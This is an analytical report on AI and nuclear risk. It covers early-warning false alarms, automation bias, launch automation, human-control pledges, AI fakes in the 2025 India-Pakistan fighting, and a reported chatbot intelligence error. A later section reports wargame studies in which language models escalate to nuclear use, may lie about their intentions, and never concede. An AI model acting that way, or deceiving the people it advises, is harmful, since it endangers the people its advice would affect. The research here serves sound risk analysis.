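This is much higher than any of the medians for a nuclear catastrophe, but it is the probability that deterrence fails, which could happen without a war. For example, one state might become able to destroy another's forces and use the advantage only to make demands. A related Metaculus question, on whether there will have been a third world war within five years of AGI, stood at 8 percent. To get from the 30 percent to a probability of nuclear war, an analyst would need to know how likely war is if deterrence fails and if it holds. If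 those probabilities were 10 percent and 1 percent, both invented figures, the total would be 3.7 percent, and the failure of deterrence would account for 2.7 points of it. Even those 2.7 points would not be the AI-attributable risk, because deterrence might have failed during those years without AGI.

A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 major threats to human health in October 2026. It considered two of them capable of causing human extinction this century: malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and AI specialists at 3 percent.

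The commission took these forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, which asked about nuclear weapons separately. Williams and colleagues report that the tournament's median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100, and the median specialist gave 8 percent.

Because the commission treats AI and nuclear war as separate threats, its list doesn't show how much of the nuclear danger comes from AI. A war that began when AI misread a radar signal would involve no malicious use, so it would presumably count only as nuclear conflict. A war that someone provoked with an AI-generated message could fit both categories. The commission calculated the health burden of each threat separately, and Dockrill warns that adding them up would count some harm more than once.

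### Does splitting the question help?

Splitting a forecast into steps can make it worse because the errors multiply. Kwong and colleagues point out that a 10 percent chance at each of five steps gives 1 in 100,000, while a 1 percent chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Someone whose estimates are three times too high at all five steps will overestimate the result 243-fold. If the errors are equally large but go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about 12-fold. In that case, splitting the forecast into five steps is worthwhile only if the forecaster's direct estimate of the total would have been off by more than 12-fold.

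Adding estimates is much safer than multiplying them. If an analyst estimates five channels and each estimate is within a factor of three of the truth, the sum is too, provided that the channels all add risk and don't overlap. Most of the risk of a large error comes from multiplying long chains of probabilities within the channels.

The survey offers some evidence on overlap. Participants judged the AI policy and five other general policies, including a crisis communications network and a review of each country's safeguards against accidental use. They then judged all six together.

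| Group | Remaining risk if the six separate answers are multiplied | Remaining risk when asked about all six together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 64% | 58% |

Multiplying medians is only approximate, since the median person differs from question to question. But the experts' separate answers imply a considerably larger reduction than they expected from the package. That makes sense if the policies overlap, for instance because a communications network would stop some of the same false alarms as the reviews. The superforecasters' separate answers imply a smaller reduction than they expected from the package, as if the policies slightly reinforced each other. Without the direct question about the package, an analyst would have had to guess at both effects. The comparison can't show whether the separate answers or the package answer is more accurate.

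Splitting the forecast did expose mistakes that a single number would have hidden. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of a catastrophe if an event happened and again if it didn't. Some participants gave two answers that were both higher than their overall forecast, even though the overall forecast must lie between them. Fifty of the 151 participants had at least one answer removed because of an inconsistency like this or because it contradicted their written reasoning, but the removed answers made up less than 5 percent of the forecasts.

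It also helped people who disagreed about the total find something to work on. Estimates from participants in all three Carnegie workshops implied a 40 to 45 percent chance that, if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 more people had died. Kwong and colleagues conclude that governments should pay more attention to preventing alerts early in a crisis, a conclusion that didn't require agreement on the probability of nuclear war.

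None of this shows that splitting makes the total more accurate. The Carnegie participants gave no separate overall forecast to compare with the one their steps implied, and the nuclear catastrophes in the survey have not happened. Researchers could test the method on more frequent events, such as whether a border clash kills 500 people within a year. They could ask one group for the probability directly, ask another to estimate the steps, and see which group was more accurate over several hundred cases. If the second group did better, that would justify more confidence in splitting the early stages of a crisis, where such cases exist, but it would be much weaker evidence about the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

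## Does AI make a false alarm more likely to end in a launch?

During the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov believed the computer had made an error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. If he had, the Soviet leadership might have ordered retaliation at once, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop*.

A false alarm leads to war only if people believe it and then launch, and automation affects how many people have a chance to stop it. Early-warning errors and automated command therefore belong in one calculation:

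rate of mistaken launches = rate of false alarms × chance that people believe an alarm × chance that belief leads to a launch

"Believe" here means that officers tell their leaders the attack is real. In 1983 the alarm sounded, but the chain broke at belief.

Only the rate of false alarms has ever been estimated from proper counts, and the public American figures that Barrett and colleagues used are from the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether people believe false alarms, but not with officers who run nuclear warning centres. Estimates of the chance that belief leads to a launch rely almost entirely on judgment.

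### How fewer alarms can mean more danger

Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every 1,000 days and people believe 1 percent of them. A new AI system then cuts false alarms by 90 percent, but people trust it more and believe 20 percent of those that remain.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that people believe one | 1% | 20% |
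| False alarms acted on per day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The new system makes a tenth as many errors, but people now act on a false alarm about once in 137 years instead of once in 274, so the risk has doubled. The system would have lowered the risk if people believed fewer than 10 percent of its false alarms. If the AI also gave leaders more time, and this halved the chance that a believed alarm leads to a launch, the risk of a mistaken launch would return to its original level.

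People can come to believe a larger share of false alarms even if nobody trusts the machine too much. For example, an old system might produce 1,000 false alarms, of which 990 are obvious mistakes and 10 are convincing enough to fool people. If AI removes 900 of the obvious ones, people will believe 10 of the remaining 100. The share they believe has risen from 1 to 10 percent, but the same 10 dangerous alarms remain, so the AI has saved officers work without making anyone safer. Tests of such a system should therefore count how many convincing alarms it removes, as well as how many it removes in total.

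AI could enter the chain in several places, with a case for improvement and a case for harm in each.

| Use of AI | What it changes | Best case | Case for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and combining sensor data | False alarms | It recognises faulty sensors and harmless objects | It misreads something unlike its training data |
| Presenting warnings to officers | Belief | It shows the evidence, so officers can check it | Officers accept a warning because the system is usually right |
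| Preparing information for leaders | Launch | Faster analysis leaves more time to think | Fast answers encourage a fast decision |
| Launching automatically | Belief and launch | Leaders who trust it to retaliate can wait out a doubtful alarm | Nobody is left to reject a false alarm |

The strongest case for AI improving warning systems is in processing sensor data. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI can process data far faster than people can, which could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. But Singer's objection to automated launch, the lack of nuclear wars to train on, applies to warning systems too. Engineers also have to choose how sensitive to make the system. A government that fears a surprise attack might use a better detector to catch fainter signs of a launch and accept as many false alarms as before.

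### Why most alarms would still be false

How much people should believe an alarm depends on how common real attacks are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose, again for illustration, that a real attack happens on one day in a million and that neither system would miss it. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, the old system raises 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so about 0.1 percent of its alarms are real. The AI system raises 100 false alarms and one true one, so the share rises to about 1 percent. Officers who believe 20 percent of the AI system's alarms are therefore much too trusting.

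Some extra trust is reasonable, because each alarm is now ten times as likely to be real. But if officers believe alarms ten times as often, they cancel the whole benefit. They would do better to set a threshold, such as passing an alarm up the chain of command only if it is more likely to be real than not. On an ordinary day, that rule would reject a single alarm from either system.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 per day, the same rule gives an alarm from the old system a 50 percent chance of being real, and one from the AI system a 91 percent chance. The officers' belief about how likely the enemy is to attack now matters as much as the quality of the detector. If they believe the chance is one in 1,000 when it is still one in a million, they will be 91 percent sure that an alarm from the AI system is real, when the chance is actually 1 percent.

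A computer can also make this kind of mistake more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their view of American aggressiveness. Its bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. A modern system for predicting an enemy's intentions could therefore make officers more likely to believe a false alarm, even if the system isn't connected to the sensors.

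### Do people believe the machine?

Experiments on soldiers and cadets are more reassuring than the invented 20 percent. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

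In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and experience with AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

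They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people doubted a correct AI far more often than they followed a wrong one. The 45 percent figure is doubtful, because if about half the advice was right, it would mean the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

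Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers said that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they said it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. This effect of reputation may be the study's most useful result for the false-alarm chain. If a better warning system produced a tenth as many false alarms but made people about 1.8 times as likely to believe each one, the same ratio as among the cadets, the risk would still fall by about four fifths. The illustrative example uses a twentyfold increase in belief, which is far larger than the increase among the cadets.

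But the cadets had no long experience of the AI being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right for ten years may therefore be much less alert than a cadet who has just started using it. Nobody in the experiment risked starting a war, and that risk could make real officers more careful or more willing to defer.

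*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, found the opposite of automation bias. In two experiments with a close replica of a real AI targeting system, 2,015 Israeli military personnel showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

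The last finding complicates the common proposal to make AI safer by having it explain its recommendations. Explanations might help an officer notice a false alarm, but they also made people more willing to act on the machine's recommendation, which is good only if the recommendation is right.

Experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI-generated information had no detectable effect on people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. This is a poor guide to how officers in a warning centre would decide, because they learn of missiles only through sensors and software.

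People can also die when operators distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The same could happen in nuclear warning if software correctly reported that an alarm was false and frightened officers overruled it. An analyst would therefore need to know how often officers believe AI when it wrongly reports an attack and how often they believe it when it correctly reports that there isn't one, not just whether they trust AI in general.

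Other evidence supports the more pessimistic view. Participants in the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) pointed to a considerable literature in which people follow a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts Petrov with the American forces who prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel after a chatbot's mistake. That incident shows that trained personnel can believe a false AI report, but one case can't show how often they do.

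Most of these experiments also test one person at a time, whereas CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the bias to technical design and organisations as well as users. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. In that case, even a sceptical officer might have to relay a false alarm.

### More time or faster decisions

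If officers believe a false alarm, the outcome depends on the leaders. Advocates of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more time. Participants in the Federation's workshop discussed this as a key objective, but they also worried that quick analysis may encourage quick decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. If AI saves ten minutes of analysis, leaders could spend that time checking the warning, or they could decide ten minutes earlier.

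Participants also noted that governments have other ways to give leaders more time to decide, some of which may be less risky. If a change of doctrine would give a president the same ten minutes, the time gained is a weak reason to accept the risks of AI.

Shanahan adds that leaders may not know when AI has shaped the information they receive, because it could enter through ordinary intelligence systems far removed from the nuclear ones. A president who would normally distrust a machine's judgment would then not know to question it.

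No experiment or historical record shows how much AI changes the chance that a false alarm ends in a launch. The closest case is the Russian alarm of 1995, which involved no AI adviser. An analyst can therefore only estimate a range for the effect. AI advice might also influence leaders in a crisis with no false alarm, but that is part of a wider question.

### Taking people out of the chain

Under full automation, neither officers nor leaders could stop a false alarm from causing a launch. If a state connected its weapons directly to the AI warning system in the example, the first false alarm would start a nuclear war, on average after 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A single month of this arrangement would carry a 0.3 percent risk of war. If human leaders made the decision instead, and launched on one in ten of the false alarms that officers believe (also an invented figure), the same detector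 would take about four years to create the same risk.

The one well-known historical system had more safeguards than that. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A false radar track alone would not have met these conditions, and a person still had to decide whether to launch. The danger of automation therefore depends heavily on what triggers the system and whether it is normally switched on.

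A state could also automate its launch decision to threaten others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would also destroy the government making it. A computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to. By handing the decision to a computer, a leader might convince an opponent that the threat is real, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

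Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop*, later retitled *Out of the Loop Again*, with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version humans controlled the weapon, and in the other an AI system would launch it automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

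The results below compare the automated threat with the equally explicit threat under human control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Expected risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
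| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points higher | No significant difference |

The second experiment used milder wording. Participants in the first had read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement because people might be able to override a real system.

The politicians were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they did not think it was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down.

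These experiments suggest one reason a state might automate the decision to launch, which bears on the dispute between Singer and Horowitz about dictators. Even a dictator who wanted to keep the decision might give it up if doing so helped him win territory, although an advantage of about ten percentage points in a survey seems small for such a risk. The experiments do not measure how likely an automated system is to launch by mistake, and the answers about accidents are only participants' impressions.

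A leader might also get much of the advantage by falsely claiming to have automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states have an incentive to bluff about automation and that such a claim would be extremely difficult to verify. A bluff would leave humans in control of the false-alarm chain, but it could still be dangerous. The Federation's workshop noted that states may assume the worst about a rival's automation and escalate because of a mistaken belief.

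Fear might be a stronger motive for automating a counterstrike than ambition. RSN's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider in which players faced the possible loss of their command systems. In many of the games, players who feared a total breakdown wanted algorithms to decide on a counterstrike. The games are weak evidence about what governments would build, because players rarely explained how this would work and the games were short and stressful by design. But they suggest that people who would reject automation in calm times might want it in an emergency.

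### What governments have promised

Four of the five major nuclear powers have said that humans should control nuclear decisions. Their promises differ in how much of the decision-making process they cover.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | 2022 statement with France and the United Kingdom, 2024 statement with China, and a provision in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 |
| France and the United Kingdom | 2022 statement with the United States |
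| China | 2024 statement with the United States |
| Russia | The one major nuclear power missing from the four as of 2025 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | Not parties to either joint statement |

The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Saltini and Pan's objection about false data applies to it. The 2022 statement, a working paper for the United Nations, is broader. Its three signatories promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include early warning, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan points out that the US State Department put similar language in a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

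None of these statements is a treaty. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said President Trump had not rescinded the agreement with China as far as anyone knew, and according to Futurism, a senior official said the administration supports human control. The Federation's workshop found no agreed understanding of what that control means in practice.

American law goes a little further. In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress sought to protect the working of the weapons and the validation of messages from commanders, as well as the human actions that carry out a president's decision, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning. The law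 therefore leaves room for AI to change both the number of false alarms and how readily officers believe them, and it sets no limit on either. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the next defence bill. That provision concerns military AI and autonomous weapons in general.

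The public knows little about the AI already in these systems. Participants in the Federation's workshop said that the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning software that follows programmed rules, to combine data from several command centres for early warning. They thought the country was probably exploring machine learning, which learns patterns from data, but did not know whether it was considering generative AI such as chatbots. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. Rule-based software has helped to process warnings for years, and whether it counts as AI is partly a matter of definition. This helps explain why Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 of plans to put AI directly into nuclear command, while others said it was already there.

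For an estimate, whether software is rule-based or learns matters more than whether it is called AI, because past false alarms came from systems closer to the rule-based kind. Participants in the Federation's workshop also knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be used in nuclear command. Without such metrics, even officials with access to classified data might struggle to tell whether a new system had made a mistaken launch less likely.

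The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. An editorial from the same organisation, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. It also urges states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Abandoning them would give leaders time to discover that an alarm was false, even if AI had made their officers too willing to believe it.

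## Do false information and AI advice make crises more likely to turn nuclear?

A confrontation between nuclear-armed states can end in nuclear war without any false warning of missiles. Leaders may misread what the enemy is doing, or decide that using a nuclear weapon first is their least bad option. The risk from crises is

rate of nuclear use = number of crises per year × chance that a crisis turns nuclear

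Unlike Model A, this formula doesn't separate the pressure to escalate from the restraint that stops it, because almost none of the evidence about AI distinguishes the two.

AI could change either the number of crises or the chance that each one turns nuclear. A false report about a ship's cargo could start a crisis, while a forged order or a hawkish AI adviser could make an existing one worse. Extra crises may be milder than the usual ones, in which case the total risk would rise by a smaller percentage than the number of crises. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear states have ten crises in a decade, each with a 0.5 percent chance of turning nuclear, and that AI mistakes add two minor ones with a 0.1 percent chance each. The number of crises rises by 20 percent, but the risk rises by only 4 percent. If AI instead made each of the original ten a fifth more likely to turn nuclear, the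 risk would rise by 20 percent.

### Fabrications in the India-Pakistan fighting

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, which Pakistan denied, and launched missile strikes on 7 May. The fighting lasted nearly 100 hours, and people on both sides spread false reports about it. For *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 posts about the conflict, and some of the most popular false ones did not involve AI.

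| False claim | Where the images came from | Views of one post |
|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes left Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | AI image generator | 9.6 million |
| Pakistani jets were shot down over the Indian city of Bhuj | Flight simulator | 2.2 million |
| A drone hit the same stadium | AI image generator | 1 million |
| India bombed targets in Pakistan | Footage of Gaza | 727,000 |

Recycled footage was the most common kind of false content from both countries, so much of the confusion would have existed without AI and belongs in the baseline.

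AI made it easier to fake a statement by a particular official. One video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhary, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Several outlets ran the story and later removed it, according to Radio Free's *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* (2025), a repost of an investigation by the Indian fact-checkers Alt News. Alt News noticed that his lips didn't match the words and traced the footage to a video from the previous December.

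The claim most relevant to nuclear risk is that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the fighting. Nazir and Imtiaz make this claim in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* but give no source. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) had made the same claim a few weeks after the conflict. A search found no fact-check of the clip, so its existence and reach remain uncertain.

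The evidence is better for another nuclear fabrication, a story that radiation was leaking in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues found several accounts posting nearly identical versions of it around midnight on 12 May, one of which shared a forged government letter. Soch Fact Check examined a memo about the supposed leak and found a nonexistent agency, a malformed email address and an incorrectly drawn national emblem, all mistakes typical of AI. But the fighting had ended by 12 May, so the story could not have influenced it.

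None of these accounts shows that a fabrication changed a military or political decision. Khan and colleagues say that false content contributed to real escalation by shaping public opinion and diplomatic narratives, but their evidence consists of posts and view counts. Their closest evidence of an effect on the government is that an Indian cabinet minister shared a false report of a naval attack on Karachi. The picture in that report was of a 2023 naval exercise, and no AI was involved.

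A fake could still matter without fooling any leader. If fakes convince millions of people that their side is winning, their government may find it harder to accept a ceasefire. A flood of fakes could also make leaders doubt genuine information. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools are eroding military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). A leader who trusts no recording would ignore a forged declaration of a nuclear alert, but might also ignore a real video of the enemy standing its forces down.

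The May 2025 crisis is a single case with a great deal of synthetic media and no nuclear use, so it rules out even fewer estimates of the risk than the Cold War's proxy wars do.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military reportedly came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) sets out the sequence of events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

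An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board. Officials called off the operation only when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

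The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the error reached other officers in a format they associated with proper analysis. They had less reason to question it than if they had seen a chatbot's answer.

All of this depends on four people whom CNN did not name, and searches found no source independent of CNN's report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, comments on that report and adds no separate evidence. The news agency story *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, also rely on CNN. A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the episode, and told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's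 AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Three senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, but *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

If CNN's account is right, the episode is evidence about the first factor, the number of crises, but much weaker evidence about the second. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Several things would have had to go wrong first. If, to use invented numbers, an error this serious led to a boarding half the time, a boarding led to US-China fighting 2 percent of the time, and such fighting turned nuclear 1 percent of the time, each error would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear use.

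One such error would hardly change the total, but ten a year would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard, more than a third of the 0.26 percent implied by the nuclear experts' median forecast. So it matters a great deal how often these errors happen. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other serious AI targeting failures had gone undisclosed. According to Schuler, different parts of the military use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output, so perhaps nobody is counting the errors. An analyst would also need to know how often intelligence officers make comparable mistakes without AI.

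### What AI models choose in simulated crises

AI advice can also reach a leader directly. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a letter in which two senior House Democrats asked President Trump about his use of chatbots. They cited press reports that in December 2025 he spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The letter does not show that Grok's answers affected his decisions, and Venezuela has no nuclear weapons. But if the reports are accurate, a president can get a chatbot's advice on using force without any analyst checking it first.

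Researchers can't observe leaders taking AI advice in a nuclear crisis, so they study what language models recommend. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models, all now obsolete, escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

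| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling covers alerts and posturing in which nobody uses a weapon. The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so all-out war occurred in three of 42 appearances. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very aggressive option.

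The 95 percent in Payne's overview of nuclear escalation is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Singer's commentary mentions simulations in which models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, but across Payne's three models the rate of tactical nuclear use was about 76 percent per appearance. The share of games in which at least one side used tactical weapons could be higher. Even 76 percent may be too high, because the four levels are points on a single escalation ladder, so a model that jumped straight to threatening strategic strikes might count under tactical use without having fired anything.

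GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something else about those scenarios could explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering in any of the 21 games. The most accommodating move any model made was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

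Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, models chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, such as a statement that the state's survival was in danger. They gave every version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

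The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE, a Chinese model) to 23 percent (GLM, also Chinese) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation most often, in 58 percent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though the situations were otherwise identical. The added sentences raised the rate for three models.

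GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its results show how much the format matters. It reached the tactical level in 64 percent of games in Payne's simulation but chose nuclear use in no more than 1.9 percent of answers in the benchmark. A game gives the model more chances to use a weapon, but this explains only part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 1.9 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 26 percent of games.

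Both studies are also becoming dated, because newer models have superseded all three that Payne tested and at least four of the benchmark's eight (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.7). Neither study shows whether the newer models are more or less likely to escalate.

### Why these rates are not probabilities of war

Using 76 percent, or even 1.9 percent, in the crisis formula as the chance that a crisis turns nuclear would be a serious mistake, because these rates describe a model's choices, and no leader is known to follow those mechanically. Four powers have signed joint statements promising human control, and Jensen and colleagues count Russia, India and Pakistan as having made some form of the same promise.

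The scenarios also begin in a crisis or conflict designed to be dangerous. An analyst would have to multiply any such rate by the frequency of equally dangerous crises, which are much rarer than crises in general. Payne's games added other pressures. Every game had a winner and a loser, and both leaders were AI models, so an aggressive choice by one could provoke the other.

The rates aren't stable even for a single model. In the benchmark, only 43 percent of escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An analyst could raise or lower the rate by changing the question.

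History provides a rough check. Nazir and Imtiaz count at least three nuclear crises between India and Pakistan since 1999. If each had carried a 76 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance that all three would pass without it would have been 1.4 percent. Evidently, human leaders behave differently from Payne's models, real crises differ from his scenarios, or both.

Treating the rates as probabilities could even be dangerous. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners who repeatedly see an AI model recommend a first strike in wargames will start to consider a first strike normal and carry that view into a real crisis.

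Estimating the risk requires knowing how the advice affects the person who receives it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that leaders without AI would use nuclear weapons in 1 percent of crises. An AI adviser recommends nuclear use in 2 percent of crises, all cases where the leader would otherwise have held back, and persuades the leader one time in 20. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. But if the adviser also talks leaders out of a tenth of the nuclear attacks they would otherwise have ordered, that removes 0.1 points, and the risk stays at 1 percent. Neither study measured how often advice persuades anyone, so neither can show whether AI advisers would raise or lower the risk.

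### Could AI help leaders manage a crisis?

The case for AI in a crisis is that it could help leaders check the incomplete and often false information they already have to act on. Fact-checkers in 2025 exposed several fakes with fairly simple methods, such as looking for earlier copies of a picture, but they couldn't keep up. Of the 437 posts that Khan and colleagues examined closely, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. According to South Asian Voices, satellite images helped refute some inaccurate claims, but balanced reporting struggled to keep pace with events. AI could speed up the work of comparing images and tracing their origin.

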